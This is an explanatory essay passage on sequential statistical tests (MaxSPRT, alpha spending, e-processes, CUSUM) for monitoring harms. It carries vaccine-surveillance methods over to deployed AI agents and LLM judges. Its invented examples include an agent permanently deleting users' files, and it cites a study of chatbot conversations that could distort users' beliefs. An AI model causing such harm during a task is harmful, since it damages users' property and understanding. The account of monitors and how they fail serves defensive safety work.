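Davis first writes that the test for a doubling produced the signal, but later attributes it to the 20% test. Only the later version fits the arithmetic. In an invented example, a monitor has recorded 240 events when 200 were expected.

| Relative risk chosen in advance | Calculation | Log ratio |
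|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 240 × ln 1.2 − 0.2 × 200 | +3.8 |
| 2.0 | 240 × ln 2 − 1 × 200 | −33.6 |

The data are about 43 times as probable if the risk has risen by 20% as if it has not risen, which is enough for a signal at the boundaries above. But if the only alternative considered is a doubling, the data overwhelmingly favor no increase, because 240 is much closer to 200 than to 400. Both calculations are correct, but the second shows only that the risk has not doubled, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of safety.

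In a test for a doubling, the log ratio tends to fall whenever the true relative risk is below about 1.44 (1 ÷ ln 2). If lost files increased by 40%, the test would therefore usually end with a reassuring result. When the true relative risk is close to 1.44, the log ratio can also stay between the boundaries for a very long time, which prolongs monitoring. *Trial Sequential Analysis* suggests that the potential for long monitoring is one reason few medical trials adopted the test.

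### How MaxSPRT removes the choice

Investigators could hardly let a vaccine's apparent safety depend on a number they had picked with little evidence. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved the problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Instead of fixing R, the analyst uses whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best. For Poisson counts this is simply the observed count divided by the expected count, c ÷ μ. Putting it into Wald's log ratio gives

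LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

when c is greater than μ. Otherwise the LLR (log likelihood ratio) is zero, because the data contain no sign of an increase.

Choosing the best-fitting risk after seeing the data makes the ratio as large as it can be, so Wald's upper boundary would produce too many false alarms. MaxSPRT therefore uses a higher threshold, called the critical value. It has no lower boundary, so the analyst sets a maximum length of monitoring, expressed as an expected count, and stops there if no signal has appeared. Longer monitoring requires a higher critical value because the ratio has more opportunities to cross the threshold by chance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) provides exact critical values.

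For the 240 events against 200 expected, the LLR is 3.76. If the analyst had planned to stop at 200 expected events and required at least three events for a signal, the critical value would be 3.86. The evidence therefore falls just short of a signal, and MaxSPRT gives this one answer instead of two.

In continuous testing, a single early event can trigger a signal unless a minimum number of events is required. With monitoring planned up to 10 expected events and no minimum, one event would be enough if it occurred before the expected count reached about 0.012. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of about three to six events, or four if a single number is needed. Because the minimum rules out some early false alarms, the critical value for later signals can be lower. Counting must still begin with the first user, since the first three or four people could all be harmed.

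### A worked example with an AI agent

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company with the file-tidying agent monitors permanent losses (files that nobody can restore). It expects one loss per 100,000 sessions if the agent adds no risk, based on long experience with an older tool. It plans to monitor a million sessions, in which it would expect 10 losses at that rate, and requires at least three losses before declaring a signal. For a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value is 3.064.

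After 200,000 sessions the expected count is 2. If users have suffered six losses, the LLR is (2 − 6) + 6 × ln 3 = 2.59, which is too low to count as a signal. If they have suffered seven, it is (2 − 7) + 7 × ln 3.5 = 3.77, which is high enough. Six losses would look alarming in a one-off test, since chance alone produces six or more only 1.7% of the time when two are expected. The sequential test requires stronger evidence because the company keeps checking from the first session to the millionth.

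| Sessions so far | Expected losses | Losses needed for a signal | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |

Early on, only a very large increase can produce a signal, but by the end, 19 losses are enough when 10 were expected. The company can print this table before launch so that during an incident nobody has to calculate a logarithm or argue about whether a count is high.

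The thresholds assume that losses occur independently. If every fault destroyed the files of exactly two users, eight losses against two expected would be four faults against one expected. The company would calculate an LLR of 5.1 instead of the correct 2.5. It should therefore count the underlying faults as well as the affected sessions.

### What the test can detect

Kulldorff and Silva also calculated how often MaxSPRT detects increases of different sizes. The figures below are for a minimum of three events and a 5% false alarm rate. The last two columns give the average expected count at the time of the signal, counting only cases with a signal.

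| Monitoring ends at | Power, relative risk 1.5 | Power, relative risk 2 | Power, relative risk 3 | Time to signal, relative risk 2 | Time to signal, relative risk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expected events | 32% | 73% | 99% | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 49% | 94% | Nearly 100% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 83% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 8.9 | 2.8 |

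The company's plan would almost certainly detect an agent that tripled the rate of permanent losses, after about 230,000 sessions on average. It would detect a doubling about 75% of the time. If the agent raised the rate by 50%, the plan would miss it 68% of the time, so a million sessions without a signal would not be enough to declare the agent safe.

Extending the plan to five million sessions would raise the power to detect that smaller increase to 83%, and would hardly delay the detection of a tripled rate. Kulldorff and Silva consider this trade-off worthwhile for vaccines, because running an existing monitoring system for extra months costs little, while every week's delay in detecting a serious problem exposes people throughout the population. But a company that replaces its model every few months, and restarts the test each time, may never reach five million sessions.

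An average can also dilute a problem that affects only some users. If the agent tripled the risk for the fifth of users who store files on a shared drive and left everyone else's unchanged, the overall relative risk would be 1.4, and the company's plan would probably miss it. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extends the test to effects that vary with observable characteristics such as age.

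MaxSPRT is well established for vaccines. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 studies that monitored vaccines in near real time. Of these, 61% used a version of MaxSPRT, and more than half tested weekly. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests of the same kind. But Gandhi and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, found no study that had applied such monitoring to any other medicine. They suggest that it suits vaccines because the exposure is brief, most reactions of interest soon follow, and many people receive a new vaccine quickly.

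Some AI harms fit that description fairly well, though slow ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, do not. When an agent deletes a file or makes an unrequested purchase, it does so during a session that the company has logged, and a popular agent runs millions of sessions in its first weeks.

### Spending the false alarm rate over time

MaxSPRT with a constant critical value is one way of distributing a 5% false alarm rate over a period of monitoring. Statisticians call the general approach alpha spending. Before monitoring begins, the analyst chooses a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% can be used by each stage. At each look, the analyst subtracts the amount used at earlier looks from the total allowed so far, then sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm at this look is no larger than the remainder.

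*Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes two common shapes. In both formulas, t is the fraction of the planned evidence that has arrived. For incident counts, t would be the expected count so far divided by the expected final count.

- The Pocock type, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), spends the budget fairly evenly.
- The O'Brien–Fleming type, 2 − 2Φ(1.96 ÷ √t) for a 5% total, saves most of it for the end. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

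| Share of planned evidence | Pocock type | O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If the company in the example took its first look at 2.5 expected losses, a quarter of the way through, the Pocock type would require seven losses for a signal and the O'Brien–Fleming type eleven. Many clinical trials use the O'Brien–Fleming type because early results are unstable and the organisers don't want to abandon a promising comparison too soon. For permanent file loss, the Pocock type seems better, since four more people would lose their files while the company waited for stronger evidence. The O'Brien–Fleming type might suit a minor harm if the only response was to withdraw a useful product.

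Spending functions became popular because they don't require anyone to fix the number or dates of the looks in advance. DeMets and Lan developed the idea after a trial of a heart drug whose safety board met on calendar dates, although its statistical method assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. This flexibility would let an AI company hold an extra review after a worrying report, but an analyst could abuse it by adding looks whenever the count came close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that deliberate abuse can at worst double the false alarm rate, but that the effect is very small with the two shapes above.

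The analyst still has to estimate the total amount of evidence in advance, which is awkward for a product whose use might grow tenfold or collapse. E-processes don't require this estimate, but they have somewhat less statistical power.

### Events that change after the test

All these methods assume that data stay the same once the analyst has tested them. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026), Silva and Maro point out that medical records often change later, for example when a doctor revises a first diagnosis or an audit finds a wrong code.

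Their simplest example is a vaccine study that compares the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one in three chance of falling in the first period. The probability that the first four events all fall in that period is (1/3)^4, or 1.2%. This is within the 2.5% that the analyst allotted to the first test, so it counts as a signal. Someone then discovers that one of the four events happened in the later period. The probability of three or more out of four is 11.1%, more than twice the total allotted to the entire study, so the corrected data would not have produced a signal.

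Silva and Maro then simulated Poisson monitoring in which some of the counted events turned out not to be real. They also tested a remedy they call robust alpha spending, in which the analyst decides in advance how many events might later drop out and sets thresholds high enough to tolerate that number. The table gives the resulting false alarm rates when the intended rate is 5%.

| Events that were not real | No allowance | Allowance for 1 | Allowance for 2 | Allowance for 3 |
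|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated runs, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little. Three spurious events more than triple the false alarm rate, and an allowance of the right size returns it to its original level. But the allowance also delays detection. When every event was real, allowing for three spurious ones lengthened the average wait for a signal about a doubled risk by 46%.

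Allowing for errors in the data can delay a signal unnecessarily. Silva and Maro reanalysed a study of a known side effect in which 16 of the first 20 events had occurred in the treated group. Ordinary thresholds produced a signal at once, but allowing for one error raised the threshold to 17 and postponed the signal. When the researchers downloaded the data again several months later, one event had disappeared from the comparison group, which strengthened the case against the treatment.

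Reports of AI incidents are likely to be revised more than medical diagnoses, because the first report is often a user's guess about what the software did. In the worked example, seven losses against two expected produced a signal, with an LLR of 3.77. If engineers then find that one user had emptied the recycle bin himself, six losses remain and the LLR drops to 2.59, below the threshold. Six losses are still three times the expected number, so the correction does not show that the agent is safe. The company should record both the original signal and the correction, and continue to investigate the remaining six losses.

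Silva and Maro find other ways of handling revisions unsatisfactory. Some analysts freeze the data at each test and keep using counts they know are wrong. Others ignore the earlier tests and start again with a fresh 5% chance of a false alarm, which brings back the inflated false-alarm rate that sequential methods exist to prevent. Vaccine researchers also wait for records to become more complete. Gandhi and colleagues mention a delay of 12 weeks in some Vaccine Safety Datalink studies, and say that analysts commonly aim for data that are at least 90% complete. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who could not wait that long adjusted for the usual delays instead. Twelve weeks may be most of the time that a version of an AI agent is in use.

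For rare and serious harms, a company can avoid much of the problem by investigating each report before counting it. Nineteen reports of permanent loss in a million sessions are few enough for engineers to check within days. The company can't check thousands of minor complaints this way, so it would need an allowance based on its own history. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same set of records repeatedly and measuring how much it changes. In one simulated example, with about 10% of events misclassified in either direction, an allowance of two was enough because the errors largely cancelled out. Errors in complaints about AI may not cancel out, because investigations will more often find that the agent didn't cause a loss it was blamed for than find that it caused a loss nobody had blamed on it.

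The expected count must follow the same rules as the observed count. Suppose the company took its baseline of two losses from unreviewed complaints about the older tool, but counts complaints about the new agent only after engineers investigate them and reject the invalid ones, normally 30%. If the new agent doubled the risk, users would send in four complaints on average, and 2.8 would remain after review. The company would then calculate a relative risk of 1.4 instead of 2.

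### Baselines with too little data

The ordinary Poisson version of MaxSPRT treats the expected rate as known exactly, but companies will usually have to estimate it from an earlier version or another product. If the older tool had caused 10 losses in a million sessions, the best estimate would be one per 100,000, but a 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000. At 200,000 sessions, the expected count could be from 1 to 3.7. If it were 3.7, seven losses would give an LLR of only 1.2.

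The conditional MaxSPRT allows for this uncertainty by comparing the amount of use in which the new events occurred with the amount of use behind the historical ones, rather than comparing the new count with a fixed expectation. The new agent accounts for 200,000 of the 1.2 million sessions, so if it adds no risk, each of the 17 losses had a one in six chance of involving it. In a one-off test, the probability that seven or more involved it is 1.5%. Treating the baseline as exact gives 0.45%, which makes the evidence look about three times as strong as it is.

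Silva and Maro advise using the conditional version when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group to be monitored. If the company planned to monitor a million sessions, it would need at least five million comparable past sessions to rely on the ordinary version.

### Baselines that are wrong

More historical data do not help if they give a misleading baseline. The 240 events against 200 expected could come from a product that raises the risk by 20%, or equally from a harmless product whose true expected count was 240 all along. MaxSPRT cannot distinguish the two cases, and more data only strengthen the apparent evidence of harm. If the count stayed 20% above a mistaken baseline, a harmless product would almost certainly trigger a false alarm by the time there were 1,200 events against 1,000 expected. The LLR would then be 18.8, far above the critical value of 4.2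 for monitoring of that length.

When the developers of the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested their methods on whooping cough vaccines, their first analysis found more seizures with the newer type of vaccine, although earlier studies had found fewer. Davis explains that recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data, and the newer vaccine was in use during the later years. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, they found fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, as expected. An AI company could similarly mistake better reporting for more harm if it added a complaint button or a better detector at about the time it launched a new model.

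Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how much such errors distort results. They used records of the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign and chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Any signal for one of these negative controls was a false alarm. They compared outcome rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, adjusted for age and sex, and tested monthly for nine months at an intended false alarm rate of 5%.

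Without correction, 28% of the negative controls produced a signal. MaxSPRT reduced this only to 18.3%, because it corrects for repeated looks but not for a poor comparison. The researchers then used the negative controls to estimate how wrong the baselines tended to be, and raised the critical value to allow for errors of that size. Together with MaxSPRT, this calibration reduced false alarms to 5.4%. In their simulations, however, calibration often left more real increases undetected.

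Historical baselines are nevertheless the usual choice. Gandhi and colleagues found them in 78% of the studies they reviewed. Bu, Schuemie and colleagues extended the comparison to six US databases in *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*. They report a false alarm rate of about 27% for MaxSPRT, against about 5% for a Bayesian method that also learns from negative controls. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier comparison, and both studies evaluated methods of their own. But their remedy does not affect the central finding that a test set to a 5% false alarm rate can produce several times that rate when the baseline is wrong.

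An AI company could use complaints about problems its agent cannot cause as negative controls. For the file-tidying agent, these include forgotten passwords, billing errors and losses from folders it has no permission to open. If complaints about all of these also rise 20% above their expected counts, users have probably become more willing to complain, and the company should not attribute a 20% rise in reported deletions to the agent. The set of controls needs to be fairly large, typically 50 to 100 in the vaccine work, and similar enough to the suspected harm that the same errors affect both. For example, publicity about deleted files may well increase complaints about files but not about bills.

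Changing the comparison may work better than correcting it. Schuemie and colleagues also compared the 28 days after each person's vaccination with other time that season for the same person. With MaxSPRT and no calibration, only 2.2% of the negative controls produced a signal. The company could compare how often users lose files during or just after a session with the agent and how often the same people lose files at other times. A general change in users' willingness to complain would then affect both rates equally. The company would still have to allow for people running a tidying agent when they are reorganising their files, which is when they would be most likely to lose something anyway.

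## Running automatic alarms inside an AI company

An AI company knows how many sessions took place and can have software score every one. For any harm that leaves a trace in its logs, it therefore doesn't have to guess how many cases go unreported, as a regulator who relies on complaints must. The scorer may be a classifier (a model trained to recognise one kind of event) or a judge (a general language model that follows written grading instructions).

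Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A weaker model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones and a stronger model rated the rest. The stronger model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Users would probably not have complained about most of these. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received higher approval than average.

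Such figures depend on how accurate the judge's ratings are. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a human's "severe". The cheap model also discarded just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

When harm is rare, a judge's small errors matter more, because false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A million sessions produce about 1,090 flags, of which only 90 are correct. If the harm rate doubles, the total rises to 1,180. If the judge becomes slightly stricter and wrongly flags 0.11%, the total rises to 1,190. These increases are so similar that the number of flags alone can't show whether harm doubled or the judge changed.

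### Evidence as a bet

Suppose for now that the judge is reliable and that the company will accept one harmful event per 1,000 sessions. An e-process tests the claim that the harm rate is within this limit by betting against it. The company starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets on every session at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the stake should not grow on average, however long the betting continues, so a large stake is evidence that the harm rate is too high.

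To set the odds, the company chooses an alternative rate that it wants to detect, here 3 in 1,000. Each session then multiplies the stake by the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test, worked out one session at a time:

- a harmful event multiplies the stake by 0.003 ÷ 0.001 = 3
- a harmless session multiplies it by 0.997 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.998

At the acceptable rate, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997 ÷ 0.999) = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the company loses money on average.

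The alarm threshold is 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the company accepts, so a rate of 5% gives a threshold of 20. After 1,000 sessions with four events, the stake is 3⁴ × 0.998⁹⁹⁶, or about 11, which is below the threshold. With five events it is about 33, which triggers the alarm.

The $20 threshold follows from the bet being fair. Imagine 1,000 companies whose products all meet the acceptable rate, each starting with $1. If more than 50 of them typically reached $20 and stopped there, the group would end up with more than its original $1,000, but fair bets cannot increase the total on average. So at most 5% of the companies should ever reach $20. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the company check its stake after every session and continue for as long as it likes, whereas MaxSPRT needs a planned end.

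| Sessions so far | Events expected at the acceptable rate | Events needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 700 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 185 |

As with Wald's test, a poor choice of alternative can hide a real increase, though it does not cause extra false alarms. With the whole stake on 3 in 1,000, a 50% increase would usually go unnoticed. The company can guard against this by betting 50 cents on 3 in 1,000 and 50 cents on 1.5 in 1,000. If 100,000 sessions then produced 150 events, the first bet would be worth almost nothing and the second about $25,000. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, re-estimate the alternative from earlier results before each bet. Each bet stays fair because its odds don't depend on the outcome being bet on.

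Watching many harms at once requires a higher alarm threshold for each. For 100 harms and a total false alarm rate of 5%, the stake for each harm must reach 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 to raise an alarm. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching this threshold takes only a few more events. After 1,000 sessions, an alarm would need nine events instead of five.

### Watching for a change

An e-process that starts at launch tests whether the harm rate has been acceptable since launch, so it reacts slowly to a fault that appears later. If the invented product has the expected ten events in its first 10,000 sessions, the stake falls to about $0.0001. If a faulty update then triples the harm rate, the stake takes more than 9,000 further sessions on average to reach $20.

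A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by resetting the stake to $1 whenever it falls below $1. With the same bets and threshold, it would detect the faulty update after about 1,900 sessions on average. Factories used statistical charts like this long before software companies did. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) traces them to Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1931 and E. S. Page's CUSUM of 1954.

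The CUSUM chart reacts faster but offers a weaker guarantee. A harmless product has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the e-process, but it will eventually trigger a CUSUM chart, because the chart keeps discarding evidence from good periods. Engineers therefore control the average time until a false alarm, known as the average run length. In the example, a threshold of 20 gives an average run length of about 27,000 sessions, or some 37 false alarms a month for a product with a million monthly sessions. Raising the threshold to about 640 reduces that to roughly one a month but lengthens the average detection time to about 4,500 sessions.

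*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off with models that predict patients' risk of disease. Raising the CUSUM threshold from four to eight standard deviations increased the average run length from 10 monitoring periods to 52. The chart then detected 38 of 48 artificial changes instead of 41, and the median delay grew from zero to two periods. In this setting, reducing false alarms weakened detection only slightly, though a safety team might still regret missing three more changes.

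Newer methods called e-detectors combine the two ideas by starting a new e-process at each moment a change might have happened. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that they can control the average run length without assuming independent observations. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives one version with that guarantee and another that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second gives less weight to later changes, so it detects late faults more slowly.

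A company could run an e-process for each launch and a CUSUM chart for everything afterwards. Both alarms need a baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations in which a fixed baseline raises alarms when agents legitimately learn, while an adaptive baseline can miss an agent that slowly turns harmful.

### An alarm that fired in every run

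The guarantees above hold only under their assumptions. In the example, the bet is fair if the next session has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, whatever has happened so far. Sessions need not be fully independent, but harmful events can't come in bursts. Suppose they still average 1 in 1,000 but always come in threes, because users whose request goes wrong try it twice more. Each burst multiplies the stake by 27, so one unlucky user in the first 150 sessions can trigger the alarm alone. The chance of a false alarm rises from about 3.5% to 26%.

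Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a similar alarm on real data. Their system corrected the output of forecasting models as new observations arrived. The alarm tracked the size of the corrector's errors and, when it detected a change, made the corrector adapt faster. It assumed the error scores were exchangeable, meaning any ordering of them was equally likely. On artificial scores with that property, the alarm fired in at most 1 of 60 runs.

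The researchers then tested three versions of the system on five real datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic data, using three forecasting models and repeating each combination three times. The alarm fired in all 135 runs. If the assumption had held, the expected number would have been at most about seven.

Some of those alarms may have been right, because real weather and traffic do change. The researchers also fed the complete system artificial data with a fixed pattern and random noise, so any alarm would be false, and the alarm fired in all 60 runs. Exchangeability had failed because the scores came from a corrector that was learning, although the experiment did not identify which part of the loop was responsible. In the real data, successive forecasts also shared 95 of 96 time steps, so one error tended to follow another.

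Switching to another detector did not help. Han and Qu replayed the scores through CUSUM-style e-detectors, which also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

The automatic response then made the forecasts worse. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, the alarm fired every five to ten steps and kept the corrector in its fast-adapting mode. With one forecasting model, the final average error was 0.36 without the alarm system and between 2.6 and 3.1 with it. With the other two, errors grew so large that all six runs had to stop early. Later tests traced these runaway errors to one part of the response, which reset the corrector's estimate of its own uncertainty. The runaway errors did not occur when the true values arrived 96 steps late, but the system still did worse than the corrector alone. The most useful component was a simple rule that limited the influence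 of extreme readings, which had no statistical guarantee.

This is only indirect evidence about safety monitoring, because it comes from one configuration of one forecasting system, and a company that scores separate conversations with different users would not have overlapping forecasts. But conversations have other sources of dependence. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier replies, tools feed results back into later prompts, and developers update the models. Counting underlying faults, as with MaxSPRT, reduces the problem of bursts, but the company still has to test whether it reduces it enough.

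### Telling a changed product from a changed judge

An alarm can also fire because the judge has changed. Many companies use a judge that another company hosts, and the host may update it without notice. If the scores get worse, engineers might withdraw a sound product or dismiss a real fault as a change in the judge.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The product never touches the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. One e-process watches the product's scores and another watches this gap. If only the product's alarm fires, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor alarm fires before the product's alarm, or within a set period after it (the guard window), the verdict is that the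 judge changed.

Li tested the design on two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300. The featured setup used 200 anchors and rescored one after every fifth item. Li replaced the judge with a different Gemini model to imitate a silent upgrade, and separately gave the original judge a stricter prompt. The table compares three ways of watching the anchors, and each cell gives the result for assistant answers, then for summaries.

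| Method | False alarms with no change | Upgrade detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test on recent scores | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, is an ordinary test at the 5% level repeated after every observation. In many of the runs where the judge changed, the z-test had raised an alarm before the change. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but usually missed the upgrade, which moved most scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

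Detecting a change in the judge is easier than attributing it correctly. The stricter prompt lowered the product's scores too, so either alarm could go off first. With a guard window of 300 items, Li attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. In another test, which lowered the judge's scores artificially, the setup had only 50 anchors and rescored one every 20 items. The product's alarm usually went off first, and the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

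In the featured setup, a cheap judge scored every item and a strong judge scored only a sample. This cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, or about $1,000 instead of $1,560 per million short items at Li's prices. The setup detected a real decline in the product in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. A version at 21% of the full strong-judge cost missed most declines. These costs exclude human labelling, and long agent sessions would cost more to score.

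A safety team would need to adapt the design, since Li measured average quality and not rare harms. If harm occurs in one session in 1,000, a random set of 200 anchors has an 82% chance of containing no harmful sessions. The set should therefore include many confirmed harms, along with harmless sessions that look similar, because a small change in the judge's strictness would affect these close cases most. The team would also need to act if the judge became more lenient, since that could hide a real increase in harm without setting off the product's alarm. When both alarms fire within the guard window, Li's rule is always to treat the judge as the cause, so engineers should recheck the product after correcting the judge.

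Human labels also have limits. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Fixed anchors become outdated as products and standards change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people relabel about 300 fresh items a week, with extra weight on new material. The company requires its judge to score no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. A company would benefit from using both fresh items, which can reveal problems missing from the old anchors, and fixed anchors, which make changes in the judge easier to detect.

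### Checks before relying on an alarm

Han and Qu recommend testing the alarm exactly as the company will run it, on data where nothing has changed. Testing the statistical formula alone is not enough, because in their results it stayed quiet on artificial scores but fired in every run of the complete system. A company could replay logs from a period that its staff have examined closely and found normal, then replay the same sessions in random order. If the alarm fires only on the original order, either the sessions depend on one another or something did change, and someone has to read them to find out which.

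A few replays without an alarm are weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. Even if 60 independent replays produce no alarm, the actual rate could still be almost 5%.

The company also needs to know whether the alarm detects real harm. Engineers can add test sessions with known harms to a copy of the logs, say at three times the acceptable rate, and measure how long the alarm takes to fire. This tests the screening model, the judge and the statistics together. The test sessions should include harms that look like ordinary use. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested indirect monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions. It detected every change in the transactions' visible features, but missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when those features stayed the same. Only the true outcomes, which arrive weeks or months later, could reveal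 those changes. An AI company should likewise compare its judge's scores with confirmed complaints as they come in.

If replays show too many false alarms, the company can use past runs to set the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for alarms that stop an agent partway through a task. It records the highest level the evidence reached in each past successful run and sets the threshold above nearly all of those peaks. The method works however the steps within a run depend on one another, but future runs must resemble the past ones. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5%, the company needs at least 59 successful runs. That rate applies to each run, so false alarms could interrupt up to 50,000 of a million runs that would have succeeded.

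When an alarm fires, staff will want to look for the kind of session that is failing and let each result guide where they look next. Ordinary tests don't allow this, but the bets Zhou and colleagues use remain fair as long as the auditor chooses each case before seeing its outcome. They tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but 58% of the time in its worst category, and the adaptive search learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The notes were already labelled, so this tested auditing, not live monitoring. They also warn against treating a passed audit as proof of safety, because in their simulations audits with weaker search strategies often passed systems with a serious fault.

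The company needs to test the automatic response separately from the alarm itself. Xie lists recalibration, human review and suspension of a feature among the actions an alarm might trigger. At first, the alarm could only notify staff and record what the automatic response would have done. After a few months, the company could count how often the response would have helped and how often it would have interrupted a product that was working normally.

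## Confirming a signal before acting: four vaccine and drug cases

Most of the early alarms from the Vaccine Safety Datalink's weekly tests were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years in which the project monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms. Investigators found that nine of the ten signals were spurious, and the other led to a change in national vaccination policy.

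Chance probably accounts for only a few of those nine. With 25 to 35 pairs of vaccine and harm, a 5% chance of a false alarm for each pair would produce one or two. Yih and colleagues also blame the data and the comparisons. The table lists the causes they give, with invented equivalents for the file-tidying agent.

| Cause of spurious vaccine signals | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| Imprecise background rate | The expected count comes from a few months with an older tool |
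| Change in true incidence or in coding | A new operating system loses more files, or staff adopt a new complaint label |
| Unsuitable comparison group | The company compares office users with home users |
| Other confounding | People with chaotic folders choose the agent and lose more files anyway |
| Miscoded outcome | The classifier counts a moved file as a deleted one |
| Chance | Several unrelated losses fall in the same week |

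The project's investigators checked each signal internally, and only the real one reached outside officials. This spared parents nine false scares, but the public had to depend on those investigators to recognise a true signal.

### From an alarm to a decision

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's database of drug reports, uses a three-step process. Star, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, describe it:

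1. **Statistical screening.** Software removes suspected duplicates and ranks pairs of drug and reaction. In this case the ranking favoured pairs with disproportionate reporting, complete and recent reports, written descriptions and cases from several countries.
2. **Initial manual assessment.** Staff check whether the product information already describes the reaction. They then read the reports briefly and reject those with a more likely explanation or too little information.
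3. **In-depth assessment.** Scientists and clinicians judge whether the drug caused each case, search the literature and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to publish.

Star and colleagues applied the process to reports about children. Screening produced 55,108 combinations of drug, reaction and age group, and staff spent a week reviewing 472 of them. They found that 291 were already known and that 152 had a better explanation or too little information. Two needed more reports, and 27 went on to in-depth assessment, which produced eight published signals. Three of the eight later led to new information on product labels.

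Two of the eight signals came from how people had used the drug. One involved off-label use of dextromethorphan, and the other young children who had accidentally taken olanzapine. A ratio cannot distinguish such cases from ordinary side effects, and they may need a different remedy, so someone has to read the reports. None of the 27 potential signals involved a child under two, but staff had reviewed only 50 combinations for that age group. The researchers say the method needs more work for these children.

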